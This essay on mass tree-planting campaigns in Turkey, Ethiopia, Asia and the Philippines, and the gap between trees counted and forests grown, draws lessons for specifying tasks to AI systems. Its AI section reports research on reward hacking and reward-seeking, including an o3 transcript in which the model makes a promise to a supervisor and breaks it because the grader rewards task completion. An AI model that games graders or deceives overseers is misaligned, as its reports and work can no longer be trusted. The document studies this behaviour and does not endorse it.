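# What failed mass tree-planting campaigns teach about specifying tasks by their outcomes

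## Mass tree planting and the gap between trees planted and forests grown

A mass tree-planting campaign is an organised effort to plant a very large number of seedlings, usually within a season and sometimes within a single day. Governments, charities and companies run these campaigns to restore damaged forest, hold soil in place, supply timber and income, and remove carbon dioxide from the air. The Bonn Challenge, an international pledge, aims to restore 350 million hectares by 2030, an area bigger than India. The main measure for many projects is the number of trees planted at the start, according to the UK Centre for Ecology & Hydrology (2022), whose scientists published a survey of planting results in Asia.

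Planted trees are easy to count, and the total makes a good headline, but it doesn't show whether the trees lived or a forest grew. The gap clearly illustrates how hard it is in general to specify a task and judge the work when the result that matters comes years after the workers have left.

### From nursery to forest

Before a tree can be planted, somebody has to collect seed, preferably from parent trees suited to the planting site, and a nursery has to raise the seedling. Both steps take equipment and trained people. *People today who plant trees successfully do it for livelihoods and income* lists them among the requirements of tree planting, along with secure land rights and long-term care afterwards. Seedlings are small when planted. *The road to recovery* (Banin, Raine and colleagues, 2023) pooled records from restoration sites across tropical and subtropical Asia and found a mean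 height at planting of 42 centimetres.

On planting day, an observer can know how many seedlings the campaign planted, of which species, and where. With a soil map and a botanist's help, the observer can also judge whether the species could survive there, but nobody can know yet how many seedlings will live. The planted seedlings are the campaign's *output*, the direct product of the work, which anyone can count right away.

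A year later a surveyor can walk the site and count living stems. The usual summary is the *survival rate*, the share of all seedlings planted, including replacements, that are alive at a stated age. If a crew plants 1,000 seedlings, replaces 300 that die, and has 950 alive at the end of the year, the survival rate is 73% (950 of 1,300). Leaving the replacements out of the total planted would raise it to 95%.

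By the fifth year, the surviving trees have come through several dry seasons and, with luck, have grown past the grasses and climbers that compete with them. Height and canopy cover are now of some use in predicting the stand's future. But a stand of healthy five-year-old trees may still be a plantation that will never replace itself. *Restoration interventions mediate tropical tree recruitment dynamics over time* states that long-term success in species-rich tropical forest depends on trees that seed themselves and survive, and that most tropical projects monitor only the first few years.

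After twenty years or more, a surveyor can compare how much wood the stand holds, which species grow there, and whether young trees are coming up underneath with the same features in old forest nearby. Even then the answer is incomplete, because some parts of a forest take much longer to recover. *Biodiversity resilience in a tropical rainforest*, a study of former cacao plots and pastures, predicted that the abundance of organisms would recover in a median of about 4 years after cacao and 26 years after pasture. For the mix of species, the medians were 52 and 77 years. *Ecological Constraints on Tropical Forest Recovery Challenge the “Long-Term” Vision* reports that large trees and dead wood also return slowly, over periods well beyond the horizons of current policy.

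The living forest is the *outcome*, the change the work is meant to produce. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity used in place of the outcome. The number of seedlings planted is a proxy for forest. Survival at one year is a closer proxy, and canopy cover at five years is closer still, but each requires a longer wait.

A *specification* is a written statement of what the client wants, the limits on the work, and how the client will judge success. The *acceptance test* is the check that decides whether the client accepts, pays for or rewards the finished work. A planting contract might require 1,000 native seedlings per hectare by 30 June, with an inspector to count them on 1 July. Even if the client wants a forest and mentions it in the contract's preamble, the contractor's pay depends on that count.

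### Eleven million saplings in Turkey

In August 2019 Turkey's agriculture and forestry ministry launched a campaign called "Breath for the Future". It first aimed to plant 3 million saplings in one go and enter the Guinness Book of World Records, according to Daily Sabah's *Turkey breaks world record for most saplings planted in 1 hour* (2019). Public interest pushed the number up. People "adopted" saplings online, and on 11 November, starting at 11:11 a.m., the ministry and its volunteers planted 11 million. The planting took three hours at 2,023 locations, according to the United Nations desertification convention's *Türkiye plants millions of trees to set the world record* (2019). Guinness certified a record for a team in Çorum province that planted 303,150 saplings in one hour, less than 3% of the day's total. The forest department of Assam, in India, broke that record in September 2023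 by planting 331,929 in an hour, according to Guinness World Records' *Most trees planted by a team in one hour*.

The survival rate of the Turkish saplings is disputed. Şükrü Durmuş, who heads an agriculture and forestry workers' union, told the newspaper Cumhuriyet in 2020 that 90% had died, citing "our research in several areas". Duvar English's *90 pct of 11 mln tree saplings planted by gov't 'died'* reports his claim and the ministry's reply that 95% of the 11 million were healthy. Daily Sabah's *Turkey aims to plant 82 million saplings by November* (2020) reports that the minister, Bekir Pakdemirli, also put the "rooting average" at 95% on 24 January 2020, when he announced a new target of 82 million saplings. Durmuş later gave a higher death rate, telling reporters for DW's *Why do most tree planting campaigns fail?* (2024) that about 98% of the trees had died in less than three months.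 He blamed the planting date, low rainfall and a poor choice of species.

The ministry's figure of 95% alive and Durmuş's first figure of 90% dead could both be accurate, because his came from "several areas". If both described the whole campaign, they would contradict each other, since 95% alive means about 10.5 million living saplings and 90% dead means 1.1 million. But suppose that 5% of all the saplings had died, all of them in places where 90% were dead. Those places would then hold about one in eighteen of all the saplings. A union team that visited only those places would have found 90% dead, and a ministry that averaged over the country would have found 95% alive. The later figure of 98% cannot be reconciled in this way, because DW gives it as a share of the trees planted.

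The press reports give no list of sites, sampling method or definition of a dead sapling for either side's number. Both sides also had a position to defend. The ministry had planted the trees, and Durmuş had warned beforehand that the season was too dry. His 90% is exactly the loss that critics had forecast. Tree counts were already political in Turkey. *Criminalizing Environmental Activism in Turkey* (Kurtiç, 2022) describes how President Erdoğan cited planting totals against environmental protesters as proof of his government's green credentials. The ministry's January figure also came only ten weeks after planting, before the saplings' first summer, so even a perfect count could not have shown whether they would survive.

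The dispute therefore does not establish what share of the saplings died. An outside body certified the planting of 303,150 saplings in Çorum, but nobody independent appears to have published a count of the survivors, there or at the other locations.

### Death rates at 176 Asian sites

Better evidence comes from sites that researchers revisited. Banin and colleagues gathered published studies and unpublished data on 176 restoration sites in South and Southeast Asia, with 221,199 planted trees of at least 625 species. Survival data existed for 148 of them. They estimated the average share of trees that had died by each age, using a statistical model that allowed for differences between sites and between species.

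| Time since planting | Sites with data | Mean share dead | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 93 | 18% | 15–22% |
| 2 years | 66 | 26% | 20–33% |
| 3 years | 33 | 33% | 21–50% |
| 4 years | 20 | 29% | 23–36% |
| 5–10 years | 26 | 44% | 40–49% |
| More than 10 years | 14 | 48% | 37–61% |

Each row of the table draws on a different set of sites rather than following the same trees as they age, so the share of dead trees can appear to fall between the third year and the fourth. Later rows also draw on far fewer sites. Only 28% of the 176 sites had a census five years or more after planting, and the median study lasted two years.

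Survival varied widely around the averages. After five years, some sites still had more than 80% of their trees and others had lost about as large a share, according to the UK Centre for Ecology & Hydrology. Existing tree cover explained part of the difference. In the first year, 9% of seedlings planted beneath the canopy of a degraded forest died, compared with 25% on open ground. At five to ten years, the figures were 31% and 54%. Broad differences in climate explained very little. Most of the variation that the researchers could explain in the first three years came from differences between individual sites, either in local conditions or in how people had planted and tended them. A planner can therefore learn little about a particular site from a national average.

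For a smaller set of landscapes, Banin and colleagues could assess forest recovery as well as tree survival. Roughly 19 years after the original logging or clearance, planted plots held on average about a quarter of the above-ground carbon of old-growth forest and a little over half of its basal area, which is the total cross-sectional area of tree trunks per unit of ground. Both estimates are imprecise, and the interval for carbon runs from 8% to 81%. Planted plots came closer to old growth on these two measures than plots that had regrown unaided. But direct comparisons between planted and unplanted plots showed no statistically clear difference in carbon, basal area or number of tree species. The researchers attribute this inconsistency to small samples and the particular mixture of sites.

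Banin and colleagues expect that their death rates are too low, for reasons that apply to almost any record of planting. Researchers who plan to publish may look after their plots better than a large campaign would, which keeps early deaths low. Sites where most trees die tend to drop out of monitoring, so the figures for later years come disproportionately from sites that did well. Studies with good results may also be more likely to be published. At one experimental site, many trees died after the survival rates were published, and a few studies left out species or sites where animals, weeds or unknown causes had killed unusually many trees. Banin and colleagues write that their estimates "perhaps better reflect restoration potential than a realistic average" of all projects.

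For most ordinary projects, the public has no survival figure to correct. *People plant trees for utility more often than for biodiversity or carbon* (Martin, Woodbury and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the websites and reports of 174 organisations that plant trees in the tropics. Only 18% mentioned monitoring, and 5% mentioned measuring the survival rate. *Many nonprofits, companies report using commercial species in tree planting projects* (2021) reports that 32 organisations mentioned monitoring survival, eight of them mentioned measuring a rate, and three gave detailed information about how they monitored. Organisations can check their trees without saying so publicly, so these figures show only what a donor can find out. They are still low, given that the donor is usually paying for trees that are supposed to live.

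### Counts still come first

The largest campaigns of 2026 still lead with the number of seedlings planted. On 3 August, Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed announced that Ethiopians had planted 805.3 million seedlings that day, just above a target of 800 million. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) and the Ethiopian News Agency's report in allAfrica, *Ethiopia Plants Over 805 Million Seedlings in Single Day* (2026), both say that some 26.2 million people took part, or about 31 seedlings each. The event was part of the Green Legacy Initiative, a national programme that began in 2019 and has planted more than 48 billion seedlings by the government's count. At the first such event, in July 2019, officials gave an exact tally of 353,633,660 seedlings in twelve hours, which Smithsonian Magazine's *Ethiopia Plants 350 Million Trees in 12 Hours* reproduces. Xinhua's article lists forest cover, biodiversity and resilience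 to climate change among the programme's aims, but gives no figures for progress on any of them or for how many of the earlier seedlings are alive. Such figures may well exist, but the announcement was not based on them.

*Bangladesh plans to plant 250 million trees* (Butler, 2026) describes a five-year plan that allots 100 million saplings to 17 coastal districts, where officials hope new mangroves will blunt cyclones and tidal surges. Another 50 million are for degraded forests, 12.5 million for cities, and the rest for riverbanks, roadsides and public land. Officials also intend to match species to local conditions, and the government is developing a public dashboard to record each tree's species, location and condition. The country banned new planting of eucalyptus and acacia in 2025. The plan's weak point is the supply of seedlings. Government nurseries raise about 7.5 million saplings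 a year, but the plan needs 50 million. Private nurseries will have to supply much of the difference, and forestry specialists warn that their quality varies and that a rushed expansion could put weak saplings, or the wrong species, into the ground.

This evidence does not establish a failure rate for tree planting. Failures draw auditors to a national programme in the Philippines and ecologists back to planted mangroves, while a plantation that grows into woodland rarely makes the news. DW's headline is about why most campaigns fail, but the article describes a handful of cases, one of them a Kenyan volunteer whose fifty saplings had mostly died, and no survey of campaigns. Press coverage probably makes planting look worse than it is, and the scientific literature probably makes it look better, for the reasons that Banin and colleagues give. Nobody has drawn a random sample that would show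 the true rate.

Some large planting projects have succeeded. DW cites the rehabilitation of the Loess Plateau in China, where a project planted 270,000 hectares with trees and shrubs. It attributes the success to the choice of species, which were native, drought-resistant and suited to the soil. That explanation is more useful than the number of hectares, which is also an output. At Kibale, in Uganda, trees do not establish themselves on the grassland without help. *Chronosequence Resampling Elucidates Tree Community and Forest Structure Recovery Patterns*, which draws on surveys of the planted forest there in 2013 and 2021, reports a gradual but partial recovery, with wide variation between sites of the same age.

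The same difficulty arises wherever one party sets a task and another, the *agent*, carries it out. The agent may be a forestry field office, a planting contractor or an AI system that acts over many steps. When developers train or test an AI system, a *grader* (a program, another model or a person) scores its work. In training, that score becomes the *reward*, which the training process adjusts the system to increase. If the grader can check only what exists on the day the work ends, nothing in the system's training depends on whether the work lasts, just as the fee of a contractor paid per seedling doesn't depend on how many trees are alive five years later.

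## Why a counted target draws effort away from the goal, in agencies and in AI systems

A fee per seedling planted changes how an agent spends its money, even if nobody breaks a rule. Suppose a hypothetical field office has a budget of 100. Planting a seedling costs 1, and weeding and watering it costs 1 more and raises its chance of survival from 20% to 70%. If the office is paid per seedling planted, it will spend the whole budget on planting 100 seedlings, of which 20 will survive. If it is paid per survivor, it will plant and tend 50, of which 35 will survive.

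| Seedlings planted | Seedlings tended | Money spent | Trees alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 14 |
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 35 |
| 80 | 20 | 100 | 26 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 20 |

While the office has money to spare, planting more seedlings produces more living trees. An analyst who had records only from offices with spare money would conclude that the number of seedlings planted was an excellent measure. Once the budget runs out, each additional seedling takes care away from one already in the ground. On average, the new seedling adds 0.2 of a surviving tree and the lost care removes 0.5, so the count rises by one while the number of living trees falls by 0.3.

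The target and the goal conflict only if tending raises survival enough to justify its cost. Tending doubles the cost of a seedling, so it has to at least double the chance of survival, to 40%. If it raised survival only to 35%, both offices would plant 100 seedlings and leave them untended.

### Pay for one task out of several

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the general result in 1991, in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. A *principal* sets the work and pays an agent, who divides effort among several tasks. The principal cannot see the effort, only noisy measures of some of the results. An agent paid a flat wage would do some of each task, out of pride or habit. But the tasks compete for effort. A crew that has planted all day, for example, has little energy left for weeding. If the principal adds a bonus for the task that is measured well, the agent does more of that task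 and less of the others.

In the simplest case there are two tasks, the principal can measure only one, and the agent doesn't mind risk. The best bonus for each unit of measured work is then

B₁ − k × B₂

where B₁ is the value to the principal of one more unit of measured work, B₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work, and k is the amount of unmeasured work that the agent drops for each extra unit of measured work. Suppose that an extra hour of planting is worth 10 to the client and an extra hour of tending is worth 12. If each extra hour of planting takes half an hour from tending, the best bonus is 4, well below the 10 that a client who thought only about planting would offer. If it takes 50 minutes, the best bonus is zero.

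Workers who are paid heavily for a measured task put less effort into the unmeasured one, so a flat wage can be the best contract even when the client can count seedlings perfectly. A more accurate count would not help, because it would still leave out the unmeasured work.

### An objective that leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a harsher result for an AI system that optimises without stopping. They describe the state of the world by L attributes that all matter to the principal. For a forest, these might be the number of trees, the mix of species, soil condition and water flow. The system's reward function refers to only J of them, where J < L.

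Under the model's assumptions, the principal is better off with more of any attribute, and the reward rises with each attribute it includes. Resources are limited, so increasing one attribute can leave less for the others. If an attribute omitted from the reward is still above its lowest possible level, the system can reduce it without lowering the reward and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the reward includes. It can keep raising its reward this way until every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level.

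How much the principal loses depends on how far the omitted attribute can fall. In the field office, that attribute is tending, which cannot fall below zero, and 20 trees survive even with no tending. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give necessary and sufficient conditions for indefinite optimisation of any incomplete objective to drive the principal's overall utility arbitrarily low.

The theorem makes strong assumptions, whereas real training runs end and attributes often support one another, as when a closed canopy protects the soil. The theorem describes the result of optimizing an objective without limit. Brief or weak optimization of the same objective may do more good than harm, as it did in the first two rows of the table. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the principal can do better by letting the reward refer to the full state of the world, or by updating the objective over time.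 A planting client could likewise revise the contract each season, but only to correct losses visible by then, and the effects of poor species choice may take five years to appear.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

This problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed in 1975 that statistical relationships break down when the rules change. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, gives priority for the idea to the social scientist Donald Campbell, who studied how people exploit the metrics used to judge them. The familiar wording came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

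That sentence covers several different failures. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant separated four of them in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018).

The *regressional* variant can occur even when everyone behaves well. Any imperfect proxy partly reflects luck, so selecting the highest scores also selects for good luck. If a donor renews funding only for sites with the best first-year survival, some of those sites will have had an unusually wet year and will later do worse than their first-year results suggested.

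In the *extremal* variant, a relationship that holds over the usual range may also fail far outside it. In ordinary seasons, an office that plants more trees may well grow more forest. Turkey's campaign went far outside that range by planting 11 million saplings in three hours. It needed one date for more than 2,000 locations, whatever the state of the soil at each. No one could have predicted from records of ordinary seasons how many saplings would die.

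In the *causal* variant, the proxy and the goal are correlated in the records, but someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal. At the Asian sites that Banin and colleagues studied, seedlings under an existing canopy survived their first year more often than seedlings on open ground. A manager with a survival target could therefore raise the survival rate by moving the planting from open ground to existing tree cover. The crews would be no better at planting, and the open ground would stay bare.

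In the *adversarial* variant, an agent with its own aims learns what the principal measures and exploits the gap between that measure and the principal's goal. For example, field offices filled mangrove quotas by planting on mudflats where the seedlings were unlikely to survive.

Fixing one of these problems may not help with another. For instance, averaging survival over several years removes much of the luck but does nothing about a manager who chooses easy sites. In *Building less-flawed metrics*, Manheim (2023) describes another problem that applies directly to forests. The outcome may arrive too late for anyone to measure, while earlier measurable results have a poorly understood relationship to it. Manheim's example is education, where grades and college completion are weak indicators of whether schooling has improved students' later lives.

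### From field offices to AI training

The tree-planting record is evidence about AI only if the same mechanism operates in both agencies and AI systems. A resemblance between a fee and a reward is not enough to show that it does.

Effort shifts away from the goal only when someone judges the work by a measure that omits part of that goal, and this applies to AI systems as much as to contractors. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) treats a reward function as a contract with gaps. Economists assume that contracts cannot cover every circumstance, because drafting them would cost too much or some of the information will arrive only later. The paper argues that "perfect reward specification is routinely not possible" either, and that AI researchers should design for a lasting divergence between what the system optimises and what people want. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*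 (2026) makes the same link to principal-agent economics and cites Holmström and Milgrom's paper.

For a counted target to draw effort away from the goal, it must also change what the agent does. A field officer reads the contract and decides how to respond. An AI system may not know that a score exists, but the score can still shape its behavior, because *reinforcement learning*, the training method that uses such scores, makes whatever preceded a high score more likely next time. In a crude invented model, a shortcut appears in 1% of a system's attempts and scores twice as well as everything else. If each round of training reproduces attempts in proportion to their scores, the odds of the shortcut double every round, and after ten rounds it appears in 91% of attempts. In a well-known example, a system that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game circled to collect points instead of finishing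 the race. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) points out that this system had no concept of reward at all.

A further condition is that work on the score comes at the expense of something else, which is less often true for AI systems than for agencies. A field office can't spend the same money on both planting and weeding, but an AI agent can often pass its tests and also write clear documentation with little extra work. Where the two don't compete, the multitask model and the omitted-attributes theorem have much less force. Training still doesn't reward the unscored quality, so it may drift. If developers also reward speed or short answers, the two compete again.

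Repetition makes the problem worse for AI. Suppose an agent finds a certain loophole once in 10,000 attempts. A contractor who works ten seasons has about a 0.1% chance of finding it. A training run of a million attempts will find it about 100 times, and each success makes the next more likely. Repetition also weakens a defence that Manheim discusses, keeping people unaware of the exact metrics that will decide their case. A contractor can learn little about a secret test from one verdict a year, but a system in training gets a score after every attempt, and those scores gradually shape it to fit the test.

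AI developers can run controlled experiments that foresters cannot. A developer can restore a saved copy of a model, change one thing, and give both versions the same task hundreds of times, but nobody can rerun Turkey's 2019 planting season with a later date and the same rainfall. The drawback of copying is that any fault a model acquires in training goes out with every copy, whereas a bad practice in one forestry field office may never reach the next, because offices differ in staff and habits.

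Field offices also faced problems that have no close counterpart in AI training. Politicians wanted announcements by a certain date, and land with rival claimants was hard to plant even where the soil was suitable. Those pressures may have contributed as much to a plantation's failure as the counted target did, so the planting record probably overstates the effect of a bad measure on its own. The record is better evidence that clients accept poor measures for years than of how strongly people or AI systems respond to them.

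### Whether understanding the goal is enough

Someone who uses current AI systems might object that this problem is limited to earlier ones. The boat-racing system had no way to infer that the point was to finish the race. A capable language model asked to make the tests pass can infer that the user wants working software, and its replies often state this. That ability could fill the gaps in the specification, as a good contractor's common sense does.

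Understanding the goal removes one source of failure, but it doesn't ensure that an agent will pursue the goal. Field officers knew that seedlings were supposed to live, and the agent in Holmström and Milgrom's model can understand the principal's wishes perfectly. The outcome depends on whether the agent follows the goal or the score when the two conflict. This is hard to observe in an AI system, because one that aims at the intended result and one that aims at the grader's approval behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended result.

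In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured *reward-seeking*, the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They changed those beliefs by training two copies of a model on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, that described fictional preferences. In one copy's documents, the grader favoured one style of code and users favoured the opposite, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents never showed a model acting on this information. If both copies then wrote code in the style their own documents attributed to the grader, the researchers could infer that the grader's preference outweighed the users'.

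The grader's preference had to conflict with another party's. In early trials, the researchers described only one party's preference, and models tended to assume that the others shared it. A model that adopted the grader's style might therefore have been trying to please the user.

The researchers mainly studied o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. They took four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. They set four parties against one another in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, fictional European Union laws. They trained 36 variants of each checkpoint, covering three features of coding style and both directions for each of the six pairs, and ran them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the grader's influence grew relative to each of the other three parties from the early checkpoints to the late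 ones. The balance changed comparatively little in the pairs without the grader.

Coding style is harmless, so they repeated the experiment to test honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a particular file-editing tool, but then needs the tool to finish the job. One copy received documents in which the grader rewards finished tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and in the other copy's documents the two were reversed.

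| Checkpoint | Promise broken when documents say the grader rewards task completion | Promise broken when documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late checkpoint had broken the promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the larger change came from the documents in which the grader rewards honesty. A second test, with the model under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern.

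In one transcript relevant to the objection, the model recalled that leadership regards any broken commitment as a serious failure, reasoned that the grader runs unit tests and that the tests would fail, and decided to make the promise and break it. The transcript shows that a model can take account of what its developers want and still act against it. Højmark and colleagues chose it as a striking example, so we can't use it to estimate how often this happens.

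The method's results also made sense for models whose leanings the researchers knew. They trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, although the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They then tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that taught them to cheat on coding tests. In the one based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the one based on Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2 in the original.

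These results come from short programming tasks, and the growth over training was seen in a single run of one model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find that growth. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret, because they had to adjust their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. The Olmo result may reflect a real difference between the models or a weak version of the treatment, but either way it is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning automatically produces reward-seeking.

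Researchers have begun to work out when to expect a counted target to draw effort away from the goal. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a formal framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, a subject previously dominated by verbal arguments. The researchers checked the framework in several training pipelines.

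*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking likelier, and explores the idea with a mathematical toy model. Suppose a model trains in 100 environments, each with its own loophole. A trick that works in one environment earns reward in 1% of the training, while a habit of working out what the grader will reward can earn reward in all of it. In the toy model, even if reward-seeking is very rare at the start, enough variety can make it dominant by the end. This complicates the usual advice to fix a narrow proxy by training on more kinds of task, since variety removes the narrow tricks but may strengthen the general habit. The toy model shows that this could happen, but the Olmo result is a reminder that the size of the effect in real systems is still an open question.

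Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the task was meant to achieve. Meinke, who supervised the o3 study, gives the example of a model that could cheat on a test, reasons that a grader would probably catch it, and does the work properly. The model does exactly what the developer wanted, and would continue to for as long as it expected a competent check. Planting a forest is an extreme case of work that can't be competently checked at the time, because the forest's condition only becomes clear after ten years. If a model's good conduct depends on what it expects a grader to notice, its understanding of the long-term goal does little to protect the client.

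### When a plain count is good enough

Counting is still appropriate when the job ends with delivery. A nursery that sells 10,000 seedlings to a forestry department should invoice for 10,000 seedlings, provided that somebody has checked their species and health. The nursery promised only to deliver the seedlings, and nothing it neglects afterwards could affect how they fare.

A count also works when the agent cannot take resources from uncounted work. Holmström and Milgrom's analysis suggests giving easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. In the invented example, the client could pay one crew per seedling to plant exactly 50 seedlings and pay another crew a flat wage to tend them. The planters could not then use the tending money to raise their count. The client would still have to inspect how well they had set the roots, because piece rates reward hurrying.

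An office also has little reason to distort its planting total when little depends on it, such as when it records the number for its own planning, with no bonus or publicity attached. For an AI system, a plain count is reasonable when each unit is complete in itself and a program can check it in full. For example, if the system must convert 5,000 images to another format without loss, and a program compares every pixel with the original, the number of images that pass is a fair measure of the work.

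## Stating the outcome and giving every objective a measure

The Philippine National Greening Program met none of these conditions. The work went on for years after planting day, the community groups that planted the trees also had to tend them, and field officials had a presidential target to reach. President Benigno Aquino III's government launched the programme in February 2011 to plant 1.5 billion trees on 1.5 million hectares within six years. The country then had about 6.8 million hectares of forest, about 40% of its 1934 forest area. In 2015 the government extended the programme to 2028 and added another 7.1 million hectares.

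The programme had five objectives: to reduce poverty, secure food supplies, keep the environment stable, conserve biodiversity, and limit climate change while helping people adapt to it. The Commission on Audit (COA), the national auditor, examined the first eight years in *National Greening Program* (2019). It found that the programme's targets and indicators were scattered across various documents and that some objectives had no indicator. Field offices did have a target in hectares, and they worked to meet it.

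### Five objectives and one number

The objectives competed for the same land. The environment department, which ran the programme, planned to put about 448,000 hectares, or 28.5% of the total, under fruit trees, coffee, cacao, rubber and similar crops. The national mapping agency doesn't count such crops as forest. The department replied that the programme was also meant to give upland farmers a living. That is true, and coffee may well do that better than native hardwoods. But a hectare of coffee counted towards the 1.5 million hectares just as a hectare of forest did. The department didn't set area targets for each kind of tree until 2013, two years after planting began.

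Biodiversity lost out in a similar way. The programme's 2012 manual told field offices to use native species as far as possible. Between 2011 and 2016, native trees were planted on about 235,000 hectares, or 14% of the area. The community groups preferred foreign species, which grow faster and earn more. When the auditors asked whether they would stay in a programme that allowed only native trees, most said no, and some offered to plant one native tree for every three foreign ones. COA suggested that the department might accept that ratio and raise the native share over time. If the government had set a ratio like this in 2011, it would have settled how much income it was prepared to trade for biodiversity. Because the manual said only "as far as possible", each office had to settle that with farmers who could leave the programme.

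The lack of measures also hid some of the programme's successes. Families told the auditors that its payments had helped put their children through college, and one Indigenous community had built new houses with the money. The auditors concluded that the programme had reduced poverty but couldn't say by how much, because the data were insufficient. The department didn't issue a procedure for recording conditions before planting until November 2014, too late for the first sites.

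### How the quota reached the field

Provincial and local officials told the auditors they had warned the central office that their targets far exceeded their capacity. The central office answered that the field offices had proposed the targets themselves. The officials said the central office had asked them for potential planting sites, and that they had never promised to plant them all in a year. If their account is right, the central office treated a list of potential sites as a one-year planting target.

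The campaign skimped first on surveys. Before planting, staff are supposed to inspect the ground, choose suitable species and find out who occupies the land. The government had already fixed the 2011 budget when Aquino issued his order, so there was no money for surveys that year, but the central office still committed itself to 100,000 hectares by the end of the year. The money arrived in 2012, and most field offices surveyed and mapped their sites but did no planning. Some officers only estimated the boundaries, because walking large tracts of steep forest land was difficult and dangerous. Their maps included land where nobody could plant, and because a site's budget depended on its area, the government set aside money for that land too. Soil analysis had no budget until 2019, although some provincial offices did it anyway with instruments borrowed from the agriculture department.

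The forest bureau's own monitoring of sites from 2011 to 2015 shows some of the consequences. It lists 21 sites where fewer than 30% of the seedlings survived because the terrain was too steep or otherwise unsuitable. At seven more, the species did not suit the site, and survival ranged from zero to 17%. Every seedling died at the largest of the seven, which covered 60 hectares. These lists include only failures, so they can't show how common such failures were. COA also warns that its own sample shows only that a problem existed.

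The rush also made it harder to reduce poverty. Community groups could earn money by raising seedlings, but they told the auditors that good seedlings take at least a year to grow and the schedule allowed six months. In Pampanga province, officials bought 5.2 million seedlings from private nurseries and other organisations for 43.5 million pesos. Local groups might have earned much of that money. Some suppliers were several hours' drive away, and long journeys weaken seedlings.

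The department disputed the finding that haste had led to waste, and pointed out that participants wanted the programme to continue. The auditors agreed that the programme had helped participants and recommended keeping it, but did not withdraw the finding.

### What happened to forest cover

| Type of forest | Hectares in 2010 | Hectares in 2015 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 1,933,686 | 2,028,015 | +94,329 |
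| Open | 4,592,720 | 4,682,764 | +90,044 |
| Mangrove | 310,305 | 303,373 | −6,932 |
| Total | 6,836,711 | 7,014,152 | +177,441 |

COA calculated that the total gain equals 11.82% of the 1.5-million-hectare target. The auditors conceded that this gain reversed the earlier decline, though a change in national forest cover doesn't prove that planting caused it. They attributed the growth of closed forest to natural regrowth, perhaps helped by a ban on logging natural forests that Aquino had imposed a few weeks before he launched the programme. New plantations could therefore explain only the gain in open forest, which equals 6% of the target.

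The comparison is a little harsh. The mapping agency gathered most of its data in 2015, a year before the deadline, and it classified plantations by age and height, so it may have left out many young ones. The target also included crops, which could never have counted toward the gain. Without them, the target would have been about 1.05 million hectares, and the total gain would have been about 17% of that.

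The target itself is also somewhat unclear. The auditors judged the programme as if the government had promised 1.5 million hectares of additional forest cover, but the department's 2011 guidelines describe the main objective as planting 1.5 billion trees on that area. An office could meet the planting target in full without adding any forest cover. The headline target had no survival condition, although the payment contracts included a survival count for the first three years. Marlo Mendoza, who wrote the programme's manual, therefore overstated the problem when he told journalists that officials measured the area planted but "do not measure how many survived and lived".

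### Forest cleared for planting

The target also did not mention the forest that was already standing. In May 2025 the Philippine news site DavaoToday, the data consultancy Thibi and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports published a study of what had happened to it. They used a University of Maryland dataset that records yearly forest loss from 2000 to 2023 in squares 30 metres wide, and left out losses caused by fire. They corrected an error of about 100 metres in the official boundaries of more than 130,000 planting sites, then laid the forest-loss data over them (Lighthouse Reports, 2025).

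They found that one hectare in every 25 had seen major deforestation, with forest cleared just before or during the replanting. Over the programme's two million hectares, that would be about 80,000 hectares. The causes they list include people felling trees to get planting money, failed attempts to grow seedlings, and slash-and-burn clearing between planting cycles, so the share cleared to qualify for money is probably well below one in 25.

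Satellites can detect that trees have gone but not why, so the investigation relies on witnesses for the motive, mostly from the island province of Palawan. Eduardo Corona, who works for a network of environmental groups there, told the journalists that he had seen people cut down large native trees, burn them for charcoal and plant mahogany and fruit trees under the programme. In the version published by PCIJ, a Philippine centre for investigative journalism, he attributes this to the quota. Officials usually have to negotiate with people who live on open land or claim it, but in forest there is often nobody to negotiate with. An office with little time could therefore clear some forest, plant seedlings there and report the area as an accomplishment.

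The forest bureau replied in writing that its partners sometimes clear vegetation to prepare sites overrun by invasive species, then replant with suitable species under technical supervision. It asked for evidence with any complaints so that it could investigate them. Bonzo, Constantaras and Lun (2025), in *Is the Philippines' reforestation drive coming up short?*, report that the bureau also said it inspects a sample of sites and that budgets limit what it can monitor after the three-year contracts end. The journalists answered that clearing invasive plants is not the kind of loss they had measured. They did not publish a breakdown of the loss by cause, so readers can't tell how much of it the bureau's explanation covers.

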